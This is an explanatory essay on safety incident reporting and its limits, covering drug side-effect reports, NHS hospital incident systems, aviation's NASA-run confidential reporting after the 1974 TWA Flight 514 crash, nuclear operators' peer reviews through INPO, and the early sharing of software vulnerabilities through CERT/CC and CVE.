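A high ratio is a reason to investigate, but it does not estimate risk. The ratio would be 10 whether the 20 reports came from 10,000 users or 10 million. It also depends on how many reports the drug's other side effects generate. If the drug also caused nausea and doctors sent in another 1,600 reports about that, the original reaction's share of the drug's reports would fall from 5% to 1% and the ratio from 10 to 2, even though the risk of that reaction had not changed.

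A disproportionality ratio of 2 means that a reaction makes up twice as large a share of a drug's reports as of the reports used for comparison. Researchers sometimes mistake the ratio for a measure of how often the reaction occurs. *Safety profiles of methylphenidate, amphetamine, and atomoxetine*, for example, explains a ratio of 2 as meaning that a reaction occurs twice as often in users of the drug as in the background population. According to *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines*, such calculations cannot quantify risk or establish a cause, and can only suggest hypotheses for stronger studies.

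Publicity distorts the ratio because it changes how often people report one reaction to one drug, while the rest of the pool stays the same. Suppose newspapers cover the suspected link in the example, and doctors who had ignored such cases begin to report them. If reports of the reaction rise from 20 to 60, the ratio rises from 10 to 27, although no more patients are having the reaction. Publicity can also hide a signal. If the newspapers instead linked the reaction to a different drug, and reports of it in the "all other drugs" row rose from 100 to 400, the ratio for the first drug would fall from 10 to 2.5.

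### How much goes unreported

To measure underreporting, researchers have to look for drug reactions themselves and then check how many had reached a reporting scheme. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share of unreported reactions was 94%, and the middle half of the results lay between 82% and 98%.

If 94% of reactions go unreported, each report represents about 17 reactions. At 82% it represents between 5 and 6, and at 98% it represents 50. Anyone who multiplied a count of reports by 17 to estimate the true number of reactions could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

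Even serious reactions often went unreported. In general practice, five studies gave a median of 80% unreported for the more serious reactions, compared with 95% for all reactions. In hospitals, the median for more serious reactions was still 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Of 674 cases over six years, the national scheme had received reports of only 4%, or about 27. That might be enough to draw attention to a drug that caused several of them, but not to show how many cases there were. A single Australian centre did much better, with reports for 71.6% of its 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

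### England's national system for hospital incidents

Hospitals also harm patients in ways unrelated to drug side effects, such as operating on the wrong site or failing to prevent a fall. From October 2003, England and Wales pooled reports of these incidents in the National Reporting and Learning System. Staff filled in a form for their own hospital, which later uploaded its records in batches. NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems* puts the total at about 30 million records over the system's lifetime.

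Its successor, Learn from Patient Safety Events, opened in July 2021 and fully replaced it in June 2024. Local systems now send records as staff enter them, and people can also record risks and examples of good care. Recording is still largely voluntary, except for deaths and severe harm that fall under separate notification rules.

The change of system shows how much a count can depend on the way people record incidents. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* compares monthly averages from before and after the changeover:

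| Physical harm recorded | Old system | New system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +30% |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +87% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128% |

Reported deaths had more than doubled, but NHS England thinks a real increase in harm is unlikely. Under the old system, hospitals checked the level of harm before they uploaded a record. The new one accepts whatever staff enter, though they can correct it later. Some staff were also new to the form, and the mix of organisations had changed. Nobody has worked out how much each of these factors contributed.

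Comparing hospitals by the number of incidents they report is also unreliable. NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* counts 804,069 incidents in three months. Among acute trusts, the organisations that run general hospitals, rates ranged from 9 to 124 per 1,000 bed days (a bed day is one patient in a bed for one day). These rates account for bed days, but they still depend on what staff choose to record. NHS England therefore warns that a low rate may reflect under-recording and a high one a more open culture. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) point out in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* that government regulators used data from the old system to assess the safety of hospitals. A regulator that treated a low rate as a sign of safety could reward trusts whose staff were afraid to report.

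Family doctors and pharmacies are nearly absent from the data. Their contracts require them to connect to the system, but only 9% of general practices and 12% of pharmacies recorded any incident in those three months, compared with all 205 NHS trusts.

### Reports compared with patients' records

Hospitals record each patient's treatment whether or not anyone reports an incident, so researchers can search these records for harm that the reports missed. *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents* (Sari, Sheldon and colleagues, 2007) did this for 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital in early 2004. Nurses screened each patient's notes for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre. Doctors then read the notes that had at least one sign and judged whether an incident had occurred. The researchers compared the incidents found this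 way with those in the hospital's own reporting system, which sent reports to the national one.

The two methods together found 324 incidents, including some that could have caused harm but did not. Staff had reported 54 of them. They were less likely to report incidents that harmed a patient (6 of 136) than those that did not (48 of 188). Excluding infections, which some hospitals report to a different system, did not change the share of harmful incidents reported. The hospital sent more reports to the national system than most, so it was not unusually secretive.

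The search of the notes was also incomplete, finding only 33 of the 54 incidents that staff had reported (61%). If it had found the same share of all incidents, the true total would be about 500 (303 ÷ 0.61) instead of 324. This estimate is rough because it assumes that staff were equally likely to report an incident whether or not it appeared in the notes. The 21 reported incidents not found in the notes were all minor.

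Reports did even worse in an American study. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten*, examined 795 patient records from three large hospitals with well-established safety programmes. Reviewers looked for "triggers" in the records, such as an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote, and followed each one up to see whether treatment had injured the patient. The study also tested the Patient Safety Indicators, a program that scans the diagnosis codes a hospital assigns when a patient leaves. The table shows the share of incidents or harm that each method caught:

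| | Review of records | Voluntary reports | Scan of diagnosis codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sari and colleagues: all 324 incidents | 94% | 17% | not tested |
| Sari and colleagues: 110 admissions with harm | 100% | 5% | not tested |
| Classen and colleagues: 393 injuries | 90% | 1% | 9% |

The percentages overstate how much a review of records can find, because each study counted only the incidents that at least one of its methods had found. Classen and colleagues addressed this at one hospital by having a separate team read all the information available on the same patients. Against that fuller search, the trigger method still identified 94.9% of patients who had suffered an injury, while the scan of codes identified 5.8% and voluntary reports none.

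The 1% figure is a little unfair to the hospitals' staff, because Classen and colleagues counted every injury from medical care, preventable or not, and a nurse may see no reason to file an incident report about a known complication of surgery. Even so, hospitals that relied on these reports would have known of only 4 of the 393 injuries.

Sari and colleagues thought it too expensive to routinely review every patient's records, and suggested that hospitals regularly review a sample. A sample is enough to estimate how often harm occurs and to show what the reporting system misses.

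### Why staff don't report

Some staff stay silent because they fear blame, but often they see no point in reporting. Hewitt and Chreim (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, interviewed 40 practitioners at a hospital in Ontario about safety problems that they could solve on the spot. Most fixed the problem and told nobody. They thought near misses were not worth reporting because no patient had come to harm, and they saw many other problems as one-off events. Each decision was reasonable given what the practitioner knew, but only someone who saw all the cases could tell whether the problems really were one-off events.

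Other staff have reported incidents and seen nothing change. In the survey for *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, 52 health workers made 65 criticisms of how their organisations handled reports. The most common, made 19 times, was that reports rarely led to any change. Another 12 were about a lack of feedback, and 7 were about blame or fear of the consequences. These views come from people who had complaints, so they don't show how common the problems are. They do suggest that promising not to punish anyone wouldn't address the main complaint.

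### Counting, learning and investigating

The psychologist Charles Vincent, who studied clinical safety at Imperial College London, thought the low capture rate was a problem only for people who wanted to count incidents. In *Incident reporting and patient safety* (Vincent, 2007), an editorial on Sari and colleagues' study, he argued that reports can give warnings and some understanding of causes, but that hospitals' monthly totals show little except how willing staff are to report. Health services had copied incident reporting from aviation without noticing that aviation already measured its accidents separately. Vincent wanted hospitals to measure harm directly, for example by monitoring electronic records, and to have clinicians study a small number of incidents thoroughly.

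Eight years later Carl Macrae, a psychologist at Oxford, made the broader complaint that hospitals collected too much incident data and did too little with it. In *Author response*, Macrae (2015) wrote that work on large quantities of this data was still distracting many health services from the collaborative work of improving care. On this view, a report is only a prompt for an investigation. It usually gives one person's brief, partial account, and a longer form won't help much because that person often doesn't yet know what went wrong. Repeated reports of the same problem show that a hospital has a good reporting culture but is failing to learn.

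The broad definition of an incident made matters worse. English hospitals asked staff to report anything unintended that had harmed a patient or could have, and falls alone made up about a fifth of 1.7 million reports. Hospitals could have counted common falls another way and kept the reporting system for serious or surprising events. Macrae's critique also proposed that reports go to a safety team independent of line managers, because a manager may filter out bad news or use a report to discipline the person who wrote it.

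Williams, Cooper and Carson-Stevens, who worked with the national data, agreed in *Opportunities for incident reporting* (2015) that collecting more reports would not solve the problem, but they defended large-scale analysis. They had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from primary care and developed a method for drawing lessons from them. Macrae accepted that such work could offer insight into the causes of common events and help people decide what to investigate.

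Experience with drugs partly supports the three researchers, because comparing thousands of reports can reveal a link that none of the reporting doctors could have seen. But that comparison needs only the product and the reaction, which a drug report names. A report that a patient fell at night seldom mentions that the ward was short of staff or that the patient had taken a new sedative, so someone has to go to the ward and ask. The British government had by then accepted a parliamentary committee's recommendation to set up an independent national body to investigate the most serious incidents in English healthcare.

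## From 1974: confidential reporting in aviation

Hospitals took the idea of incident reporting from aviation, where the American system grew out of a crash in Virginia. On 1 December 1974 Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington, when it hit a mountain about 25 nautical miles from the airport. All 92 people on board died.

### A near miss six weeks earlier

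The controller had told the crew they were "cleared" for the approach when they were still 44 nautical miles out. The captain took this to mean he could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only much closer to the airport. The controllers thought the pilots were responsible for staying clear of the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) recounts that the captain noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet elsewhere on the chart, discussed it with his crew and decided that 1,800 was still allowed.

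In October a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and landed safely. They told the airline, which in January had started a programme that let pilots report anonymously without fear of punishment. United contacted the Dulles tower and asked several other pilots to read the chart. They all read it correctly, so the airline saw no need to recommend that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, make any changes. It warned its own crews. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing such details to pilots at other airlines.

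Better sharing might have saved Flight 514, but missing information was only part of the problem. The US Air Force and TWA itself had already told the FAA that pilots could misunderstand the phrase "cleared for the approach". The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to resolve this confusion, which the agency had known about for several years, among the factors that contributed to the crash.

### Why the reports go to NASA

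The FAA opened its own reporting scheme in spring 1975. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the scheme received no reports in six months. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, implies that it received a few, because he puts the increase under its successor at about tenfold.

Pilots had good reasons not to report to the FAA, which could fine them or suspend their licences. From 1968 it had run a scheme that promised immunity for reporting near misses between aircraft, but it withdrew the promise after about a year. Reports fell so far that the FAA abandoned the scheme in 1971. Some participants also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out their data.

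The FAA offered to waive penalties under the 1975 scheme, but it was also the agency that punished pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, told the FAA that the agency could not receive the information itself. The FAA therefore turned to NASA, which had experts on human error in flying and no power to punish pilots. The FAA paid for the new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and NASA began running it on 15 April 1976.

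The new system soon received more than 5,000 reports a year, compared with the 2,000 its designers had expected. NASA's independence may explain this, but the main pilots' and controllers' organisations had also agreed to recommend the system to their members.

### One report, step by step

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot, once flew through the corner of restricted airspace near a busy airport. The controller had told him to stay out, but another radio call drowned out part of the message, and he thought he had permission to enter. He reported the incident to NASA. He tells the story in *Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID essay on the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange, one of several recent plans to borrow from aviation's reporting system.

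A report like his goes through these steps:

1. The pilot describes the event online or by post. A separate part of the form, the identification strip, holds the pilot's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. The staff include retired controllers and mechanics and both active and retired pilots, but NASA doesn't let them have ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline.
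3. If the report describes an urgent hazard, the analysts send an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation that can fix it.
4. An analyst may call the pilot to ask for more information. In 1979 analysts tried this for about 16% of reports, and reached about 70% of those people.
5. NASA removes whatever could identify the pilot or anyone else in the report. It stamps the identification strip with the date and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy.
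6. Analysts code the reports they have chosen for detailed study and add them to a public database. NASA then destroys the originals, and a monthly bulletin called *CALLBACK* prints instructive excerpts.

Few reports lead to an alert. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says the system has no authority to correct a hazard itself, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* says the system doesn't verify the reports.

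One early alert concerned a danger much like the one at Dulles. A pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night received permission to descend to 3,500 feet. He had to ask at least three times before the controller told him that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. NASA already had a similar report from another pilot, so it alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure.

### What the immunity covers

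Reporters receive two protections, confidentiality and a waiver of penalties. Confidentiality means the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. The waiver applies when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, such as from a controller who saw it on radar. The pilot can then avoid a fine or suspension by producing the stamped strip.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the conditions:

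| What the report describes | Can the FAA use the report? | Does the FAA waive the penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| An accidental violation, reported within 10 days | no | yes |
| An accidental violation, reported late | no | no |
| A violation by someone with another FAA finding against them in the past five years | no | no |
| A deliberate violation | no | no |
| A violation that reveals a lack of competence or qualification | no | no |
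| An accident | yes; NASA sends it, with the name, to the NTSB and the FAA | no |
| A crime | yes; NASA sends it, with the name, to the Justice Department and the FAA | no |

The ten days start when the violation happens, or when the person became aware of it or should have. The FAA can record a violation even when it waives the penalty. A pilot can file any number of reports, but a recorded violation removes the protection against penalties for the next five years.

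Immunity was broader until 1979, when one report still protected everyone involved in an incident, so a pilot could describe a colleague's mistake without exposing the colleague to punishment. That spring Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, proposed ending the immunity while keeping reports confidential. He said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but that immunity had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule.

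Bond's critics replied that immunity was not to blame for all of those cases. Congressman John Burton calculated that about 28% had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA about a report within the 45 days allowed. Others feared that pilots would stop reporting any event that might turn out to be a violation. Under the compromise, the waiver protected only a person who had filed a report, could prove it, and had no earlier violation. The five-year limit came later.

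The system continued after the change. Eisenbraun expected the narrower waiver to alter the data because each person involved in an incident now had a reason to file separately. Anyone counting incidents therefore has to combine reports of the same incident first, as NASA does in its database.

### Airline committees and flight data

Because NASA deletes the reporter's identity, nobody can use an ASRS report to arrange extra training for that pilot. Airlines added a second kind of programme, the Aviation Safety Action Program, that allows this. Employees report to a committee that usually has one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA, and the committee tries to reach a consensus on what to do about each report. If it accepts a report of an accidental violation, it can recommend training or a change of procedure instead of punishment. US airlines had a British model for this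 kind of cooperation. *A Long-Standing, Successful Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Duke, 2001) describes how British Airways and its unions had developed a shared safety database over more than ten years.

In these programmes the FAA itself takes part, which pilots would not accept in 1975. The FAA gives up some of its power to punish and in return learns of events that it would probably never have discovered. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (2026), which runs such a programme for charter and business operators, received 760 reports on 432 events in the first half of 2026. Of these reports, 703 were "sole-source", meaning the FAA had no other evidence of the event.

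Even willing pilots can report only what they notice and think worth mentioning. Airlines with flight data monitoring programs routinely copy the measurements an aircraft records throughout each flight, such as speed, height and engine settings. Software compares these measurements with set limits and flags events such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. To keep pilots' trust, airlines usually let only a few people, often including a union representative, learn who was flying.

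Suppose an airline's aircraft make 10,000 approaches. The software flags 300 as too fast, and crews report 6 of them. The airline now knows that 3% of approaches were too fast and that crews reported only one in fifty of those. If 200 of the 300 were to the same runway, the cause is probably that runway's procedures. But the recordings won't show what the pilots were thinking, so the airline still needs the six reports. In one of them, a crew might explain that controllers tend to give the instruction to descend too late.

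In 2007 the FAA and the airlines began to pool such data through a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data and combines it with other records, such as radar tracks. An airline can compare its own rate of fast approaches with the combined rate, but it can't look up a competitor's. Analysts could also use the pooled data to spot a hazard like the one at Dulles without a pilot's report, if aircraft from several airlines kept setting off terrain warnings over the same mountain.

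### A survey that could measure rates

Voluntary reports can't show how often incidents happen, and flight data can do so only for things that aircraft record. *Aviation Safety* (2009), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, gives an example of how unstable the number of voluntary reports can be. In 2006, an airliner crashed in Kentucky after its pilots turned onto a runway too short for take-off. ASRS then received a surge of reports about aircraft using the wrong runway, much as news coverage can prompt reports of a drug's side effects.

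NASA tried to solve this with the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), a telephone survey of randomly chosen pilots. Interviewers asked how many hours and flights each pilot had flown in a recent period and how often particular events had happened in that time. They asked everyone the same questions, whether or not the pilot had anything to report.

In an invented example, 2,000 pilots recall 80,000 flights and 160 bird strikes:

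rate = 160 ÷ 80,000 = 2 bird strikes per 1,000 flights

Two pilots on one aircraft may both mention the same strike, but they also both count the flight, so the rate is still correct. Near collisions are harder because one event between two airliners happens on two flights, and as many as four pilots might describe it.

To prepare the survey, the team studied how pilots organise events in memory and interviewed about 600 pilots in a trial that compared interviewing methods and recall periods. The full survey ran from April 2001 to December 2004. The team planned 8,000 to 9,000 interviews a year, which it thought would be enough to detect changes in rates.

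NASA did not publish the results. In October 2007, CBS News ran an Associated Press report, *NASA Mum, But Airline Mishaps More Common*, which said NASA had refused the AP's request for the data after 14 months. A NASA official had written that releasing the data could damage public confidence in airlines and the airlines' commercial welfare. NASA also cited the pilots' confidentiality, and it had told its contractor to purge the data from its computers. According to an anonymous source, pilots had described at least twice as many bird strikes, near mid-air collisions and runway incursions (aircraft or vehicles on a runway that should not be there) as other government systems showed.

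The chairman of the House science committee asked why NASA guarded the counts from its pilot survey more closely than ASRS reports, which are online and often name the airport and the type of aircraft (Las Vegas Sun's *Air Safety Details Held Up*). NASA's head promised to release the survey by the end of the year, after removing anything that could identify a pilot. An expert told Congress that the removal would take a week, according to Insurance Journal's *Under Pressure, NASA Vows to Reveal U.S. Aviation Safety Problems* (2007). NASA released the data that December, but AIN's *NASA Releases Pilot Survey Results* (2008) called them heavily redacted and reported that NASA did not intend to analyse them. By September 2008, NASA had released more detailed versions of 26,170 responses from airline pilots and 4,981 from other pilots (NASA, 2008).

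In a later review, the GAO considered the project a successful proof of concept, although it found flaws in the sampling. But the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) advised against using the public data for rates or trends, because the sample contained too many pilots of large aircraft and many answers were implausibly high. Inflated answers matter most for rare events. If 2,000 pilots report a total of 20 engine failures, and an interviewer enters one pilot's 2 as 20, the total rises to 38.

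The two verdicts are compatible, because the GAO mainly judged the survey's method, while the Council mainly judged its data. Together they make the "at least twice as many" figure hard to interpret. The other systems probably missed many events, but the survey may have counted some that were exaggerated or that happened before the period it covered.

When NASA redacted the data, it grouped the responses by year, which hid seasonal changes, and put flying hours into broad bands, which made the rates less certain. The Council thought the team should have planned from the start how to publish the data without exposing pilots. The GAO pointed out that other agencies had ways to give researchers access to sensitive data. NASA had hoped another organisation would run the survey permanently, and in January 2007 it handed an online version to the pilots' union, which never fully implemented it.

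### Investigating accidents without assigning blame

Accidents fall outside the ASRS bargain because the NTSB investigates them. The NTSB had belonged to the same government department as the FAA until Congress made it fully independent in 1975, while it was still investigating Flight 514. That inquiry had to examine the FAA's own conduct, which would have been awkward for an investigator inside the department. FAA witnesses said they had not known that pilots might misunderstand the phrase "cleared for the approach". The NTSB concluded that the evidence did not support this claim and sent the FAA 14 recommendations.

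The NTSB cannot fine anyone or order changes. American law also bars the agency's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, and the international rules on air accidents make prevention the sole purpose of an investigation. Prosecutors and courts can still hold people responsible, but only in separate proceedings. This separation gives witnesses less reason to hide mistakes and encourages investigators to keep asking why after they have found somebody's error. In this case they went on to examine the chart, the wording of the clearance and how pilots had come to rely on radar controllers.

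Independence and the ban on assigning blame both have limits. The NTSB still named the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause, though it attributed that decision to unclear procedures. It also relies on technical help from the airlines and manufacturers involved in an accident, which know the aircraft best but have an interest in the result.

### Did reporting make flying safer?

Flying has become much safer since ASRS opened. The 2007 Associated Press story reported that the rate of fatal crashes had fallen 65% in about ten years. However, ASRS was already two decades old when that decade began, and many other things had changed. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’*, the crash of Flight 514 also led to calls for equipment that warns pilots of high ground and for changes in how controllers talk to pilots. Reynard, then director of ASRS,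 wrote in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the industry had seen vast improvements in aircraft, their electronics and air traffic control equipment.

Reporting contributed to some of the other changes, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. NASA says ASRS played a key role in developing crew teamwork training around 1979 and provided considerable input into the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical times. But NASA also acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

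As in hospitals, the number of reports doesn't help answer the question. ASRS received about 400 a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but filing online is easier and airlines can now forward copies of their employees' reports. A fall is just as ambiguous. In the Air Charter Safety Foundation's programme, monthly reports dropped from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, while violations fell from six to none. The foundation suggested that safer flying, the season or lower participation might explain the drop. AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025) gives lower participation as the more likely explanation, because other reporting channels were as busy as before.

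There is better evidence that reports lead to repairs. In its first three months ASRS sent out 130 alerts, and Billings, the NASA researcher who managed the project, recorded that action was under way on 70 of them. Some of those repairs might have happened anyway. Bond said in 1979 that the FAA's regional directors had all told him ASRS had given them no significant new information. When NASA sent an alert in 2023 about confusing taxi instructions at Charlotte airport, the FAA replied that the airport already knew.

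## From 1979: how competing nuclear operators and software firms came to share failures

The nuclear power industry also had a near miss before its best-known accident, and it had eighteen months to learn from it.

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio lost the flow of water to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping. As the pressure fell, water in the system began to boil and pushed up the level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure. The operators thought the system had too much water and turned off the emergency pumps.

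Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that all five licensed operators thought this was right, because they had been trained to do it. After about twenty minutes, he worked out what was really happening. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and came to no serious harm.

On 28 March 1979, almost the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators turned off the pumps for the same reason, and part of the core melted. When Derivan saw the explanation on television, he could not believe that the operators hadn't known about Davis-Besse.

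### Where the warning stopped

Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both reactors. In November 1977 one of its engineers wrote a memo suggesting new guidance for operators. A colleague replied that the Davis-Besse crew had responded correctly, given their training. A senior engineer sent a more serious warning 13 months before the accident, and nobody acted on it. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, but the company did not tell its customers. The President's Commission on the accident found that both Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had disregarded several earlier warnings.

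A report that said only that a valve had stuck might not have helped. The company's trainers assumed that the water level and the pressure would rise or fall together, and Derivan points out that the first memo left out the fact that they had moved in opposite directions. Other operators needed to learn that their training was wrong. Even that warning might not have reached them in time, because at Three Mile Island people without a nuclear background screened the reports from other plants, and a report could take months to reach the right person.

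### Visits, grades and insurance

By August 1979 the utilities were planning an organisation to share such lessons and inspect one another's plants. The NRC official Roger Mattson (1979) noted that membership would probably be a condition of a planned mutual insurance scheme. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in December. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every organisation directly responsible for operating or building a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had belonged to it since then.

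INPO's main tool is the peer visit. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, described how these visits worked around 2010. A team of about 20 visited each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff of other utilities who joined for that visit. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took up to two more weeks to write and review its report.

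INPO gave each site a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain the grade to the others at that meeting. At a larger dinner, INPO named only the plants with a 1. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

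The grades also affected insurance premiums. The industry's mutual insurer, which could read the grades at INPO's office but not take copies, charged better plants less. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and none ever tried.

Between visits, plants report events to INPO, usually within 50 days. As of 2007, it received more than 2,000 reports a year. Its analysts look for problems that other plants could have and send warnings without naming the site. Members must act on INPO's recommendations for the most serious problems, and the next visiting team checks whether they did. One team that was following up an earlier warning about transformers found a transformer that was likely to fail catastrophically. NASA's aviation system can also send alerts, but it can't make anyone respond to them.

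After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators in other countries set up a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators. It has more than 120 members with over 430 reactors, according to the web page *our history*. Its review teams include foreign peers. At each American plant, one of their reviews replaces an INPO visit about every six years.

### Why the utilities accepted it

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that utilities learned from Three Mile Island that one company's accident could ruin them all. A nuclear executive told Claims Journal (2010) that "we sink or swim together".

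Suppose, as an invented example, that an accident at any nuclear plant would cost every other utility $500 million in shutdowns and new rules. If lending staff to a badly run plant cuts its chance of an accident next year from 1% to 0.5%, the help is worth 0.005 × $500 million, or $2.5 million, to each of the other utilities. A company that would gain customers from a rival's accident has no such reason to help.

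Rees also thought that the industry developed a shared sense of responsibility, which INPO's visits and meetings reinforced. Jack Devanney, in *why is inpo far more effective*, puts more weight on money. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the first layer of insurance, the owners of all the reactors have to contribute. The two explanations are hard to separate because the same companies were under both pressures. The sense of shared responsibility did not exist before the 1979 accident. Rees found that people in the industry remembered each utility as having been an "island unto itself".

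Peer pressure was sometimes not enough without action by the regulator. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and arranged more visits, but the problems continued until the NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

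### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

In the early 1980s a typical American reactor produced 63% of its potential output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. These figures are more reliable than counts of voluntary reports, because a shutdown is hard to hide. They don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused, since the NRC had also tightened its rules. In 1998, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output (cited in Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

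A plant can run smoothly while close to a disaster. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had been growing for years, so INPO probably visited the plant at least once during that time.

INPO acknowledges notable leaks of this kind since the early 1980s, some of which had corroded reactor parts, but it began specialised visits to look for such damage only in 2003. Davis-Besse had access to information about the hazard but had still not dealt with it.

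INPO sent every plant an account of the corrosion and the management failings behind it that same year, a much better response than in 1977. It told plants to discuss the case with all their nuclear managers and to investigate any abnormal condition they couldn't readily explain. INPO says that every American plant carried out the recommendations and that its teams checked that they had.

### The price of confidentiality

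INPO doesn't publish its reports or grades, so outsiders can't tell how often its visits miss a serious problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for not being rigorous enough at some plants and asked whether an organisation paid by the industry can be impartial. A few early evaluations, including one of the Hatch plant in Georgia, became public after a Freedom of Information Act request (NRC, *Further response to FOIA request*, 2020).

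A federal appeals court considered this conflict in 1992. INPO had been giving the NRC its event reports on condition that the agency did not release them, and a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued to obtain them. The court let the NRC keep them secret because the government might otherwise stop receiving information that companies supply voluntarily.

Secrecy matters more if the regulator relies on INPO's judgement, because the public must then trust private assessments it cannot read. According to *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), the NRC deferred to INPO in the mid-1980s instead of developing its own assessment of how well companies managed safety. Camacho reports that the NRC's chair has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans that include fewer inspections. INPO tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants,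 and stations are encouraged to show the agency their results, so the regulator is better informed than the public.

The oil spill commission thought that oil companies could adopt some of INPO's methods, but it saw obstacles to copying the whole model. The oil industry had more varied companies and technology than the nuclear industry, and firms worried about trade secrets and accusations of breaking antitrust law. The software industry has all of these obstacles and far more companies, and it developed a very different system.

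### A worm and a telephone number

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. It exploited flaws in software that many of the machines ran, and it copied itself so many times that the infected machines slowed to a halt. A common estimate, little more than a guess, is that it infected 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the network.

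Programmers at several universities soon worked out how to stop the worm, but many administrators had disconnected their machines to protect them and could not receive the emails explaining the fix. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, now called CERT/CC. Anyone could call it about an attack or a flaw. The centre would contact the software's maker and publish a warning once users could act on it.

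But for another decade, security companies had no common names for flaws. If a scanner listed a flaw under one name and the manufacturer announced a fix under another, customers could not easily tell whether the fix was for that flaw. In 1999 MITRE, which later came to hold the airlines' pooled data, launched the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list with 321 entries.

Each entry has an identifier, such as CVE-2014-0160 for Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that many websites used. The identifier contains only a year and a serial number, but anyone can attach other information to it, such as a fix, a severity score or a detection method. Hundreds of organisations now assign identifiers under common rules, mostly for flaws in their own products. They don't have to trust one another or reveal how they found a flaw.

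The list includes flaws that nobody has exploited. Since 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has kept a separate, much shorter list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The numbering system depends heavily on one funder. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its government contract was about to expire, and the agency extended it at the last moment.

### Deadlines for repairs

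Publishing a flaw at once helps attackers before users can protect themselves, but waiting for the manufacturer to fix it can leave users exposed for years. Critics accused the early CERT/CC of allowing such delays, and in 1993 some of them started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people published flaws in full.

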